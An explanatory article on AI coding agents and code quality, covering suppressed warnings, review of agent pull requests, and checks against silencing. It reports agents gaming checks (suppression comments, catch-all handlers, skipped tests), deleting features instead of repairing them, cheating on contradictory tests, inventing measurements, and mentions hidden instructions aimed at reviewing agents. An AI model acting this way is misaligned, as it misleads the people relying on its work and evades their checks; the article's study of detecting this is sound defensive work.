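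It is unclear how much suppressed warnings have distorted the published results. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI-labelled commits fixed 7,069 more code smells than they introduced, but that improvement would disappear if as few as 1.6% of the apparent fixes were suppressions. Warnings can also disappear when a commit deletes a feature or rewrites a line in a way that hides the problem from the tool.

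A suppression comment affects a study only if the researchers' tool recognizes it. Agents have a reason to silence the linter that the project uses. If that is Flake8, the agent will write `# noqa`, which Pylint ignores, so researchers using Pylint will still see any warning Pylint raises on that line. Suppression comments are more likely to hide warnings from researchers in JavaScript and TypeScript code, where many projects use ESLint, the same linter that Liu and colleagues used.

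Suppressions would bias a comparison with people only if one group used them more than the other. If agents use them more, their code looks cleaner than it is in studies based on static analysis. Nobody has yet published the counts needed to check this. Kraishan's security results aren't affected, because they come from a program that searched the text of each added line for risky patterns, which suppression comments don't hide.

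Counts of follow-up fixes and reverts don't depend on a linter, but silencing errors can lower them too. A crash at checkout might lead to a bug report the same day. If the code silences the error and the shop charges 50 instead of 95, the mistake may go unnoticed until the yearly accounts, long after the 30 or 90 days that the AIDev studies covered.

### A trial that could settle the question

A randomized trial would remove most of these biases. Several software teams would list real tasks, and researchers would randomly assign each one to an agent or to a developer working without AI. This would make the two groups of tasks similar in difficulty, kind of work and project. The researchers would also know who wrote each change instead of inferring it from a label.

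The trial would use current agents and record their exact versions. Because agents differ so much, it would need enough tasks to report each one separately. It would count faults per task, because the number of pull requests or changed lines depends on how the author works. The results would include tasks that the agent or developer failed to complete, since otherwise one group could look better by not finishing its hardest tasks.

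In the trial, every change would go through the same checks and need approval from somebody other than its author, preferably without that person knowing who wrote it. Rewriting all the descriptions in a standard form before the review may help hide the author. When Ghaleb trained a program to tell agents' PRs from people's, it did almost as well with only the title and description as with the commits and code included.

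The researchers would set the static-analysis tools to ignore suppression comments. If a tool has no such option, they could delete the comments from a copy of the code before running the tool. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) shows that deletion is feasible, because it removed markers such as `# noqa` and `NOSONAR` from two versions of the same code before comparing how agents worked with them. Some suppressions are correct, so a person would still have to judge the warnings that reappeared.

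The main result would be the number of confirmed defects after a year. Someone who didn't know who wrote the code would examine each bug report and trace it to the task that caused it. At the end of the year, testers would also search the code for unreported faults, using cases such as an order with a missing price or exactly 100 products. Without that search, the trial would undercount silenced problems.

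A trial would need about 2,500 tasks in each group to detect a difference between 2.34% and 3.68%, the rates that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found after 30 days. That size would give it an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. If following the code for a year doubled both rates, about 1,200 tasks per group would be enough. Comparing several agents separately would require more tasks.

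The agents would be at least a year old by the time the final results came out. The researchers could publish interim counts after 30 and 90 days, and start a new group of tasks whenever a major new agent appeared.

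## Whether tests and reviewers catch plausible mistakes

Projects rely on tests and reviewers to catch almost-right code before it is merged. Reviewers can try inputs that the tests leave out, but most agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset, all from July 2025 or earlier, show no sign that a person reviewed them.

### What a passing test leaves out

The shop's page counter has only one line of logic, so its two tests achieve 100% coverage. The function is still wrong for every multiple of ten.

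This fault gives a wrong result for ten of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, so a test using one of them at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it if all 100 were equally likely to be chosen. Two such tests have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²), and it takes 22 to raise the chance above 90%. A tester who thinks to check the boundary between pages needs only one test, with 100 items.

When an agent writes both a function and its tests, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. For example, if the agent mistakenly adds an extra page to every list, its test will expect 11 pages for 100 items at 10 per page. The test will pass until someone corrects the function.

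Tests from established projects have gaps too. In the experiment by Patel and colleagues, these tests missed differences in how agents' code checked inputs and handled errors. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests seldom run error-handling code, so a catch-all handler like the one that gave away the lamp would often pass.

These gaps also limit what benchmark scores can show. SWE-bench counts an issue as solved when an agent's patch passes the project's tests. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) reports that the best scores rose from under 2% to more than 70% in the about two years up to late 2025. But a patch that charged the customer 50 instead of 95 would count as a success if no test covered a missing price, and the score alone can't show how many such patches it includes.

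### How many agent PRs a person reviews

Duma and colleagues looked for traces of review on the 33,596 agent PRs in AIDev's curated subset. They found none on 61.4% of the PRs and only reviews by AI tools on another 22.7%, so 84% had no recorded review by a person.

That share includes any PR that a maintainer read and merged without a comment. The overall rate is also low largely because of Codex, the largest group in the subset. Kraishan found review records for only 5.4% of Codex PRs, compared with 51.2% of Copilot PRs, but the developer who gave Codex the task may have read the code before opening the PR.

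A comparison within the same projects is fairer. These percentages, calculated from the counts by Duma and colleagues, cover repositories that had both kinds of PR:

| Recorded reviewers | Agent PRs (9,616) | Human PRs (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI tools only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI tools | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent PRs and 30.8% of the human ones, so in these projects, agents' work was about as likely as human work to go without human review.

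On agent PRs, 25.9% of people's comments were commands to an AI tool, such as "@coderabbit fix lint failure", compared with 1.6% on human PRs. Excluding commands to AI tools and other automated services, people left about 1.4 comments per agent PR with any human participation and about 2.4 per human PR. These counts still include short comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so they overstate how closely people inspected the code. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the PRs.

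### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

A reviewer who has approved dozens of sound agent PRs may start approving them by habit. To test this, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal stages and compared the stages across all 11,429 reviews:

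| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the PR | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between January and June 2025, the approval rate for agent PRs rose, while the rate for human PRs in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone. Smaller PRs don't explain the rise either, because PR size hardly changed.

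Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers who stayed just as careful would show the same pattern if agents' code improved for any reason, because they usually have to explain the changes they request but may have nothing to add when they approve.

The researchers did not measure the code's quality, and they acknowledge that agents may really have improved. They tried to separate experience from the passage of time, but the two increase together for any one reviewer, and half the reviewers had no more than about 17 reviews to analyze. The rise was clear only for Copilot, whose approval rate went up by 9.1 percentage points between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be chance.

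The median time reviewers took to respond also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That time starts when the PR is opened, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. A stronger test would compare the faults later found in PRs that the same reviewer approved early and late.

### Duplicated logic and milder comments

Some problems are hard to see in a diff because the evidence is elsewhere in the project. Suppose the shop's code already has a function that calculates how many boxes an order needs, correctly rounding up. If an agent writes a new page counter instead of reusing that calculation, it duplicates the same logic, written differently, and a reviewer who reads only the added lines won't notice the duplication.

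Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, devised a score for this kind of duplication. They used a language model to turn each function into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes should get similar vectors. They then measured the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is how closely they point in the same direction. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ (5×5) = 0.96, where 1 would mean the same direction.

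For each PR, the researchers compared every new function with every function already in the project, after excluding functions that the PR had only moved or renamed. The PR's score is the highest similarity they found. With invented figures for the shop:

| New function | Most similar existing function | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `page_count` | `boxes_needed` | 0.90 |
| `draw_page_links` | `draw_menu` | 0.40 |

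This PR would score 0.90 no matter how original its second function was. The researchers chose the maximum because one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble. A developer may fix the original and miss the copy.

The average score was 0.2867 for agent PRs and 0.1532 for human ones, a ratio of 1.87. But all 617 PRs came from one project, crewAI, which the researchers chose because it had the most PRs in AIDev. Using the maximum also favors small PRs, because every extra function is another chance of a close match. If the shop's agent had submitted only `draw_page_links`, its score would have been 0.40. The study doesn't adjust for the number of new functions or explain how it scored PRs that added none. If those counted as zero, agents could have a higher average just because more of their PRs added functions.

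Similar vectors also don't prove duplication, because two functions can resemble each other and still need to be separate. The hand check covered only ten examples and was meant to test whether the program had correctly excluded moved and renamed functions. The result is a reasonable sign that agents reused less code in crewAI, but the factor of 1.87 doesn't mean they duplicated 1.87 times as much.

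Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments from a wider set of 3,858 Python PRs. Comments on agent PRs were more often neutral or joyful, while comments on human PRs were more often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers concluded that plausible code had made reviewers less vigilant.

This is weak evidence that agents' code fooled reviewers. A reviewer can point out duplicated logic politely, and the study didn't check whether reviewers mentioned it or compare the tone of comments on PRs with high and low duplication scores. The program was trained on general English and may misclassify technical remarks. It also found more sadness in comments on agent PRs, which doesn't fit the idea that reviewers were simply satisfied.

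Another possible explanation is that Duma and colleagues removed comments by bots but counted people's instructions to them. Instructions such as "Fix the lint failure" are neutral in tone, and people write them far more often on agent PRs.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are more cautious with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten PRs that they believed AI had mostly written. At the start of a review, 64.9% trusted such PRs less than human ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-written ones more. To approve an AI-written PR, 61.1% required more evidence than for a human one.

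The respondents also chose what they would typically do if part of a change was probably right but they had no time to verify it:

| Response | Human PR | AI-written PR |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block the PR until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| It varies | 5.0% | 5.4% |

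They also trusted passing tests less when a PR was AI-written. For human PRs, 41.0% said tests of the risky behavior most often convinced them to approve, compared with 23.8% for AI-written PRs. More than half (55.2%) said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves before approving an AI-written PR, while 28.5% said so for a human one. That kind of reasoning would catch the bug in the page counter, whose tests all pass.

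In written answers, 158 people said AI-written pull requests were harder to approve. Of these, 40.5% said the AI didn't know enough about the project, which was the most common reason, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but hides an error. People could give more than one reason.

The reviewers' answers may exaggerate the difference. Each question about human PRs appeared directly above the same question about AI-written ones, which encourages contrasting answers. Reviewers may also want to appear careful.

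Review records only partly support the caution stated in the survey. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers approved agent PRs less often than human ones in January 2025 (30.7% against 37.8%), but by June they approved agent PRs about 10 percentage points more often. In the projects that Duma and colleagues compared, people were also no more likely to take part in reviewing agent PRs than human ones. The survey is newer than these records, so reviewers may have become stricter since.

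One result suggests that reviewers check AI-generated code more closely than human code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). But the extra rounds could also mean that the AI-generated code had more to correct.

### Labels matter less than complexity

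In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept small code revisions, some correct and some incorrect. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI. This design makes it possible to separate a reviewer's attitude to AI from differences in the code.

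*Plausible Is Not Enough* reports in its summary that the label had no statistically supported effect on developers' decisions, but that they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The researchers had expected complex code to strain reviewers more. The shop's faulty page counter is easy to check because it is one line, but a reviewer could easily miss the same mistake inside a function that also handles filters, sorting and hidden products.

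If the result holds for whole pull requests, reviewers will miss more faults wherever agents make code more complex, as seems to have happened in the projects that adopted Cursor. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code may not help much, although this experiment could have missed a small effect. But a real pull request can be far longer than these revisions, and its reviewer may know the author or be able to run the code.

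Rahman, Alam and colleagues note that earlier experiments with labels gave mixed results. In a 2020 test based on an older automatic repair tool, Huang, Leach and colleagues found that 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the requests were labeled as machine-written. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 students code from a language model to check and repair. Students who knew that a model had written the code did some kinds of checks more often and performed better on some measures. Knowing the source may therefore help a developer who has time to test and repair the code, even if it doesn't change a quick decision to accept or reject it.

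### The case for replacing human reviewers

Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. He bases his argument on earlier research and offers no new data.

He says review is supposed to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of changes. People are unreliable at finding defects. He cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft, who concluded that reviews seldom catch deep errors in logic and are more useful for sharing knowledge and making code easier to maintain. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history along with the diff, and can apply the same scrutiny to every change at any hour. It can also draft a fix, run the tests and write an explanation for the rest of the team.

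Monperrus argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. The code looks right, its tests pass and a thorough check takes too much effort, so the reviewer approves it as a formality. Agents also keep producing more changes while reviewers' hours stay the same, so the queue grows and reviewers face more pressure to approve quickly.

Finally, Monperrus notes that developers at large organizations spend 10% to 15% of their working time on review, and that changes often wait a day or more for a response. As agents find more of the defects, he argues, human reviewers have fewer left to catch but need as much time as before. He proposes that a separate agent check each change and that people review only high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code and cases where the agent is unsure.

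The evidence on human reviewers supports much of his criticism. Many PRs have no recorded human review, and complexity leads reviewers to accept more incorrect code. But the fact that people miss defects doesn't show that agents catch more of them. The benchmark scores he cites measure how well agents repair faults that somebody has already described. An agent reviewing the page counter gets no bug report about an empty last page, so it has to find the fault itself in code that passes its tests.

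Field data on skipping human review are mixed. At the business-software firm, reverts didn't become more common as the share of PRs with human review fell. Among the projects Xia and Miller studied, agents' code needed somewhat more maintenance in those where more changes went unreviewed. Neither study assigned review at random, so teams may have skipped it for their safest changes or in their busiest months.

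Some open-source projects have chosen the opposite policy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found rules on AI contributions in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those rules, 74% required a person to be involved.

### What AI reviewers find

Reviewing agents do find problems that developers consider worth fixing. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 review comments by three agents in 341 Python projects and checked whether anyone had marked them as resolved:

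| Reviewing agent | Comments | Marked as resolved |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% |

About 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex were about missing or incorrect functionality, like the fault in the page counter. Only 18.1% of Copilot's were, because it commented more on documentation and alternative solutions. An automated reviewer also prompted the removal of ArchiveBox's catch-all handler.

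The resolved rates are only a rough guide to how many comments were right. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code, for example to dismiss a false alarm, and some unresolved comments had led to a fix. The researchers read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114 the developer had accepted the agent's point, in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose, and in 67 the agent was wrong. Those 470 are not typical, since only about 7% of unresolved comments received any reply.

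The age of the code is also uncertain. The researchers collected the comments in early 2026 and give December 2023 as the cut-off for the PRs. That cut-off is probably an error, because they also say the newest agent they set out to study came out in December 2024.

Other studies report less favorable figures. Developers rejected more than half of the CodeRabbit comments they replied to. The same paper on Copilot, Cursor and Codex cites research by Goldman and colleagues in which 60% to 70% of comments by language models stayed unresolved. False alarms waste time, and a reviewer who has dismissed many of them may also dismiss a correct comment.

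All these figures describe comments an agent made, so they don't measure how many faults it missed. Suppose a set of pull requests contains 100 faults and an agent makes ten comments, each correctly identifying a different fault. All its comments are correct, but it has found only 10% of the faults. To measure detection, researchers need code with known faults, and they should give the same code to people and agents.

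Even then, the score can overstate how well the agent reviews code. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) examines AI security reviews that reach the right decision for the wrong reason. It describes one that would count as a success because it blocked a vulnerable PR, although fixing the issue it reported would have left the real flaw in place. Similarly, an agent might block the shop's page counter because `per_page` could be zero. The developer would add a check for zero, and the agent would approve the new version even though 100 products still produce 11 pages.

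### Mistakes that writer and reviewer share

Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may approve a faulty change without showing doubt, and that a model reviewing code may miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes when writing code. He proposes using several reviewing agents, possibly built on different models, and requiring them to agree before a merge.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 20% of 20%, or 4%, will get past both. With a correlation of *r* between their misses, the share is 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8:

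| Correlation between the two reviewers' misses | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. The correlation for today's agents is unclear. Researchers could estimate it by collecting faulty code from several models, then having each model review its own code and the others'. If models miss more of their own faults, a team should use a different model to review code than the one that wrote it.

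Using different models as reviewers doesn't guarantee that they'll miss different mistakes, because they learn from much of the same public code and may receive the same incomplete instructions. They may also rely on what the writing agent tells them. In the chart-drawing experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes invented measurements when an automated reviewer asked about speed. Monperrus adds that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, a problem that nobody has fully solved and that human reviewers don't have.

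People also share blind spots, and two tired colleagues may both approve a long change because its tests pass. But one of them may know something that isn't in the repository. The shop's owner decides whether to refuse an order with a missing price or ask the customer to wait, and several agents could agree on the wrong choice. Monperrus makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen, and would keep human oversight for them. These changes are hard to recognize, since an agent that doesn't know about a requirement may have no reason to ask for help.

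## Whether silencing can be prevented

A project can add checks that detect silencing. Each detects only some forms, so it helps to try them all on one example.

Suppose a customer has reported the missing lamp price, and the shop's maintainer has written the test that expects a total of 95. The test fails because the program crashes. The maintainer asks an agent to get all the checks to pass, and the agent opens a pull request with these changes:

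```python
# orders.py
    for item in items:
        try:
            total += item.price  # type: ignore[operator]
        except Exception:
            continue

# tests/test_orders.py
@pytest.mark.skip
def test_total_when_a_price_is_missing():
    ...
```

Mypy and the test runner now report no failures, and the customer pays 50.

### Rules for suppression comments

The bluntest rule is a ban, enforced by a script that rejects a pull request if its added lines contain markers such as `type: ignore` or `pytest.mark.skip`. This catches the comment and the skipped test but not the exception handler. Pylint would warn about the handler, and the ban would stop the agent from suppressing that warning. But the agent could write `except TypeError` instead, which Pylint accepts and which still gives away the lamp.

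A milder rule allows suppressions that come with a written reason. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* compares the suppression comments in a file with a list at the top of the file. It would report the agent's comment until the list had an entry like this:

```python
"""
Suppressions:
    - operator: checkout() rejects unpriced orders
"""
```

According to the error message, a human must approve the entry, but the linter only checks that the entry exists. The agent could add it even if `checkout()` doesn't do what the entry claims. thailint also reports skipped tests that have no stated reason, but by default it ignores the `tests` folder, so it would miss this one. It doesn't look for catch-all handlers.

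Some tools report unneeded suppressions. Mypy's `warn_unused_ignores` setting, for example, reports a `# type: ignore` comment on a line with no error to hide. This would help developers remove leftover comments like those that Hu and colleagues found, before they start hiding new warnings. The setting doesn't report a comment that an agent adds to hide a real error.

A falling limit suits projects that already have many suppressions. CI stores the current number, say 40, and rejects any pull request that raises it. The agent's pull request would bring the count to 41 and fail. Whenever somebody removes a suppression, the limit drops. But the agent could stay within the limit by deleting an out-of-date suppression elsewhere, or by replacing 12 line comments with one that covers the whole file. Counting the warnings that the comments hide, instead of the comments, prevents both workarounds.

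### Comparing with the base branch

CI can run the agent's new code against the test files from the base branch, which is the version of the project that the pull request would change. The agent's skip marker then has no effect, and the original test fails because the result is 50 instead of 95. That failure exposes the handler as well. This check also catches deleted tests and weakened assertions. However, it fails whenever a test has to change for a good reason, so a person must approve those cases.

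A project's original tests can reveal when an agent has rewritten working code to follow outdated instructions. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex CLI rewrote working code to match an outdated instruction file in 20 of 80 runs. The projects' original tests, once restored, failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

A project can also give the agent read-only access to the tests. In ImpossibleBench, this stopped agents from editing tests but not from writing code that recognized a test. It avoided the loss of ordinary performance that came from hiding the tests.

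Configuration files need similar protection, because a pull request can loosen the settings that CI uses to check it. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file can list who must approve changes to which files. This would catch an agent that turned off `strict_optional`, but not the pull request above, which changes no settings file. Mypy also accepts settings in source files. The comment `# mypy: ignore-errors` switches mypy off for a whole file, and this comment isn't on thailint's list of those it detects.

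GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* asks human reviewers to look for the same changes. It advises them to read changes to CI before any application code and to block anything that weakens CI unless the author can justify it. Its warning signs include skipped tests, changed coverage thresholds and `|| true` after a test command, which makes a failed run count as a success. GitHub sells a coding agent, and its advice comes with no data on how many problems the checklist catches.

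### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests instead of the code. A program makes many copies of the code, inserts one small fault into each and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests pass on a copy, its fault has "survived", which means the tests have a gap.

In the agent's pull request, a fault inside the handler would survive because the agent has skipped the only test with a missing price. Mutation testing can also expose some weakened assertions. Suppose the agent had kept the test but changed what it expects, and the inserted fault makes the total start at 1 instead of 0:

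| Assertion | Total without the fault | Total with the fault | Do the tests notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `> 0` | 50 | 51 | No, the fault survives |
| `== 50` | 50 | 51 | Yes |

The second assertion does well in mutation testing even though 50 is the wrong total, because mutation testing shows whether tests react to changes in the code, not whether they expect the right answer. The tests for the faulty page counter would do well too. Changing `+ 1` to `- 1`, or `//` to `*`, makes the test with 95 items fail, but the tests still miss the original fault.

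Mutation testing is also slow. If a project's tests take 30 seconds to run, trying 200 faults one after another takes 100 minutes, so a team may want to limit mutation testing to the lines that a pull request changes.

### What still gets through

| Measure | Suppression comment | Catch-all handler | Skipped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on suppressions and skips | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Written reason required | Caught until the agent writes a reason | Missed | Caught until the agent writes a reason |
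| Report of unneeded suppressions | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Falling limit | Caught | Missed | Caught if the limit includes skips |
| Tests from the base branch | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Protected configuration | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Mutation testing | Missed | Caught | Caught through the gap it leaves |

Together these measures would stop this pull request, but they depend heavily on the maintainer's test. If that test had never existed, and the agent had written `item.price or 0` and added its own test asserting `== 50`, the pull request would contain no suppression, handler, skipped test or changed setting. The old tests would pass, and the new one would fail when faults were inserted into the code.

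GitHub also recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code. The agent's test would meet that requirement too, because the old code crashed. Only somebody who knows that the lamp isn't free would see the mistake.

### Agents that delete the feature

The agent could also have removed the order total. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents delete code instead of fixing it when a pull request breaks a project's rules, and whether better feedback prevents this.

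The experiment used 30 small pull requests to ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left the other five correct. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Most broke a rule that can't be learned from the code. For example, a project's rules might forbid database code from importing web pages, or require a test for every new command.

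Claude Code ran with three Anthropic models: Claude Haiku 4.5 (small), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) and Claude Fable 5.1 (large). In one condition, the agent had to review each pull request and fix any problems by itself. In the other, a commercial checker called CodeAssure gave the agent the location of each violation and the goal of the repair, but not the repair itself. The agent could make a second attempt if the checker still reported problems. Each model worked on each pull request five times per condition, which gave 125 runs on faulty pull requests.

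A run counted as a repair only if the defect was gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there:

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 43 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 45 |
| Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 48 |

The increases, calculated from the unrounded rates, are large but imprecise because there were only 25 faulty pull requests. The 95% confidence interval for Haiku's increase runs from 23 to 62 percentage points.

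The findings helped mainly by giving agents rules they didn't know. Working alone, the models repaired nearly all the defects visible in the code, but they repaired violations of architecture rules in at most 19 of 45 runs. Nine free analysis tools, run without project-specific rules, found only 8 of the 31 defects. CodeAssure found all 31, but its configuration contained each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke.

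Agents working alone often got rid of a defect by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added. The checker had a separate deletion check that reported missing files, and Wynter repeated the experiment with that check turned off:

| Model | Removed the feature when alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 runs | 19 | 7 |
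| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Telling agents exactly what was wrong didn't reliably stop them from deleting features. Sonnet deleted them about as often as before, and Haiku did so more often. Telling agents that the deletion itself was a problem nearly stopped it. A test that checked only whether the defect was gone would have rated Fable alone at 80% instead of 45%.

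Agents working alone also changed code that had nothing wrong with it. On the five correct pull requests, Haiku edited the code in 64% of its runs, Sonnet in 100% and Fable in 80%. Fable deleted the feature in the other 20% of its runs. With the checker, no agent edited any code, but the instructions also differed. Agents working alone were told to look for problems, while agents with the checker were told to fix its findings, and there were none.

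An agent can rely on a checker too much. In one pull request, four calls to a function were broken and CodeAssure reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four calls every time it worked without CodeAssure.

Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which develops the checker, and discloses this as a conflict of interest. The same team wrote both the checker and the program that scored the repairs, and no outsider audited the results. The outcome of every run is public, but the code changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement. The results would be more convincing if people who don't sell a checker repeated the study with a different one. The deletion result depends less on the product, because others can easily build a check that compares the list of files before and after a change.

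### Does blocking one shortcut lead to another?

Banning suppressions may push agents toward forms of silencing that are harder to see. An agent that can't write `# type: ignore` can write `item.price or 0`, which silences the warning without leaving a comment to show reviewers where to look. No published experiment seems to have measured what agents do instead when suppressions are banned.

The deletion check comes closest to testing whether silencing can be prevented, because it blocked one shortcut and left others open. Most of the blocked deletions became real repairs. With the check on, Sonnet made deletions in 27 fewer runs and repairs that compiled in 26 more. Fable gained less, partly because nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile.

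A few agents found a way around the check. In one run, Haiku emptied a file instead of deleting it. In 21 supposed repairs of Python code, agents kept the file but deleted the feature inside it, which the check couldn't detect. This happened in about one in ten Python repairs, both with the check on (8 of 70) and in all the other conditions (13 of 132). However, these agents knew what a correct repair should achieve. An agent that doesn't know what to do about the lamp's price is less likely to find the right repair when a shortcut is blocked.

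An experiment with security warnings had less encouraging results. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) used several methods to give three models warnings from static-analysis tools. In one method, Semgrep checked the program after each new line, and the model had to rewrite any code that triggered a warning.

On 73 Python tasks chosen to trigger warnings, four such methods clearly increased the share of programs that worked and had no warnings for each of the three models, giving 12 improvements. When a separate judge assessed whether the programs were secure, only 2 of the 12 improvements were still clear.

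The models didn't necessarily hide the other problems. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs with warnings had been secure from the start, so removing those warnings couldn't make them safer. The judge was also a language model, and two human experts who labelled 50 programs to test it agreed on only 33. But the results show that a drop in warnings is poor evidence of safer code, even when nobody has used a suppression comment.

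Tests can also become weaker without a skip marker. A mock is a stand-in for part of a program, such as a fake price list that always responds. Mocks are often useful, but a test that replaces too much can pass without running the code that matters. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of others. That difference could have many causes. A ban on skipped tests would not prevent agents from weakening tests with mocks.

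### When the warning is wrong

A strict ban also blocks suppressions that are correct. If `checkout()` really does reject unpriced orders, mypy's error is a false alarm, and the agent has to change working code to get rid of it. In this case there is a good way to do so:

```python
        assert item.price is not None
        total += item.price
```

Mypy accepts the addition, and the program normally stops with an error if the assumption is wrong. Other false alarms, such as the warning in the CodeCureAgent study about an "unused" field that a library needed, have no such harmless fix.

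Models may break a program to satisfy a false alarm. Lunghi and colleagues gave models some tasks that required a web server to accept connections from outside its container, a setting that Semgrep warns against. They instructed the models to put the task first if a warning conflicted with it, but the models still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which usually made the server unreachable. The models were writing single programs, and an agent that could run the server might notice the problem.

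Letting the agent decide which warnings are false avoids some of this damage but brings back some silencing. Joos and colleagues found, for example, that CodeCureAgent suppressed some real warnings. A safer compromise is to let the agent propose a suppression for one named rule, with a reason, and have a person approve it.

Human approval takes time, even for routine repairs. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that WhatsApp used in 2024 to fix linter warnings. The system ran the linters, compiled the code and ran some tests, with up to five attempts, before sending the change to a person. For one type of warning, about an unsafe code library, developers accepted 252 of 632 changes unchanged, edited 312 and abandoned 68. The study doesn't report whether any change suppressed a warning instead of fixing it.

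### Written instructions

Telling an agent not to cheat is cheaper than any of these checks, and in small experiments it works surprisingly well. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 60 programming puzzles that each had one incorrect test, and added a single sentence to the prompt:

| What the added sentence told the model | Puzzles gamed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22 |
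| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Don't write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The sentences didn't measurably reduce the number of ordinary puzzles that the model solved.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used 20 small tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% to 86% of their attempts. A notice that a human auditor would review every change had no clear effect. But when Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over a contradictory test, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Two of the seven had never cheated even without that sentence. One of these was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had gamed 22 of Ghosh's puzzles.

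In both experiments, the most effective sentence was an instruction for handling the exact conflict the model would face, but maintainers seldom know in advance where a conflict will arise. A stricter prompt also helped much less when GPT-5 worked on real projects in ImpossibleBench.

Projects usually put instructions for agents in a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agents read before they start. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word file of this kind with four agents on small projects with hidden tests. Three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI's score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, although it passed every hidden test with a neutral file of the same length.

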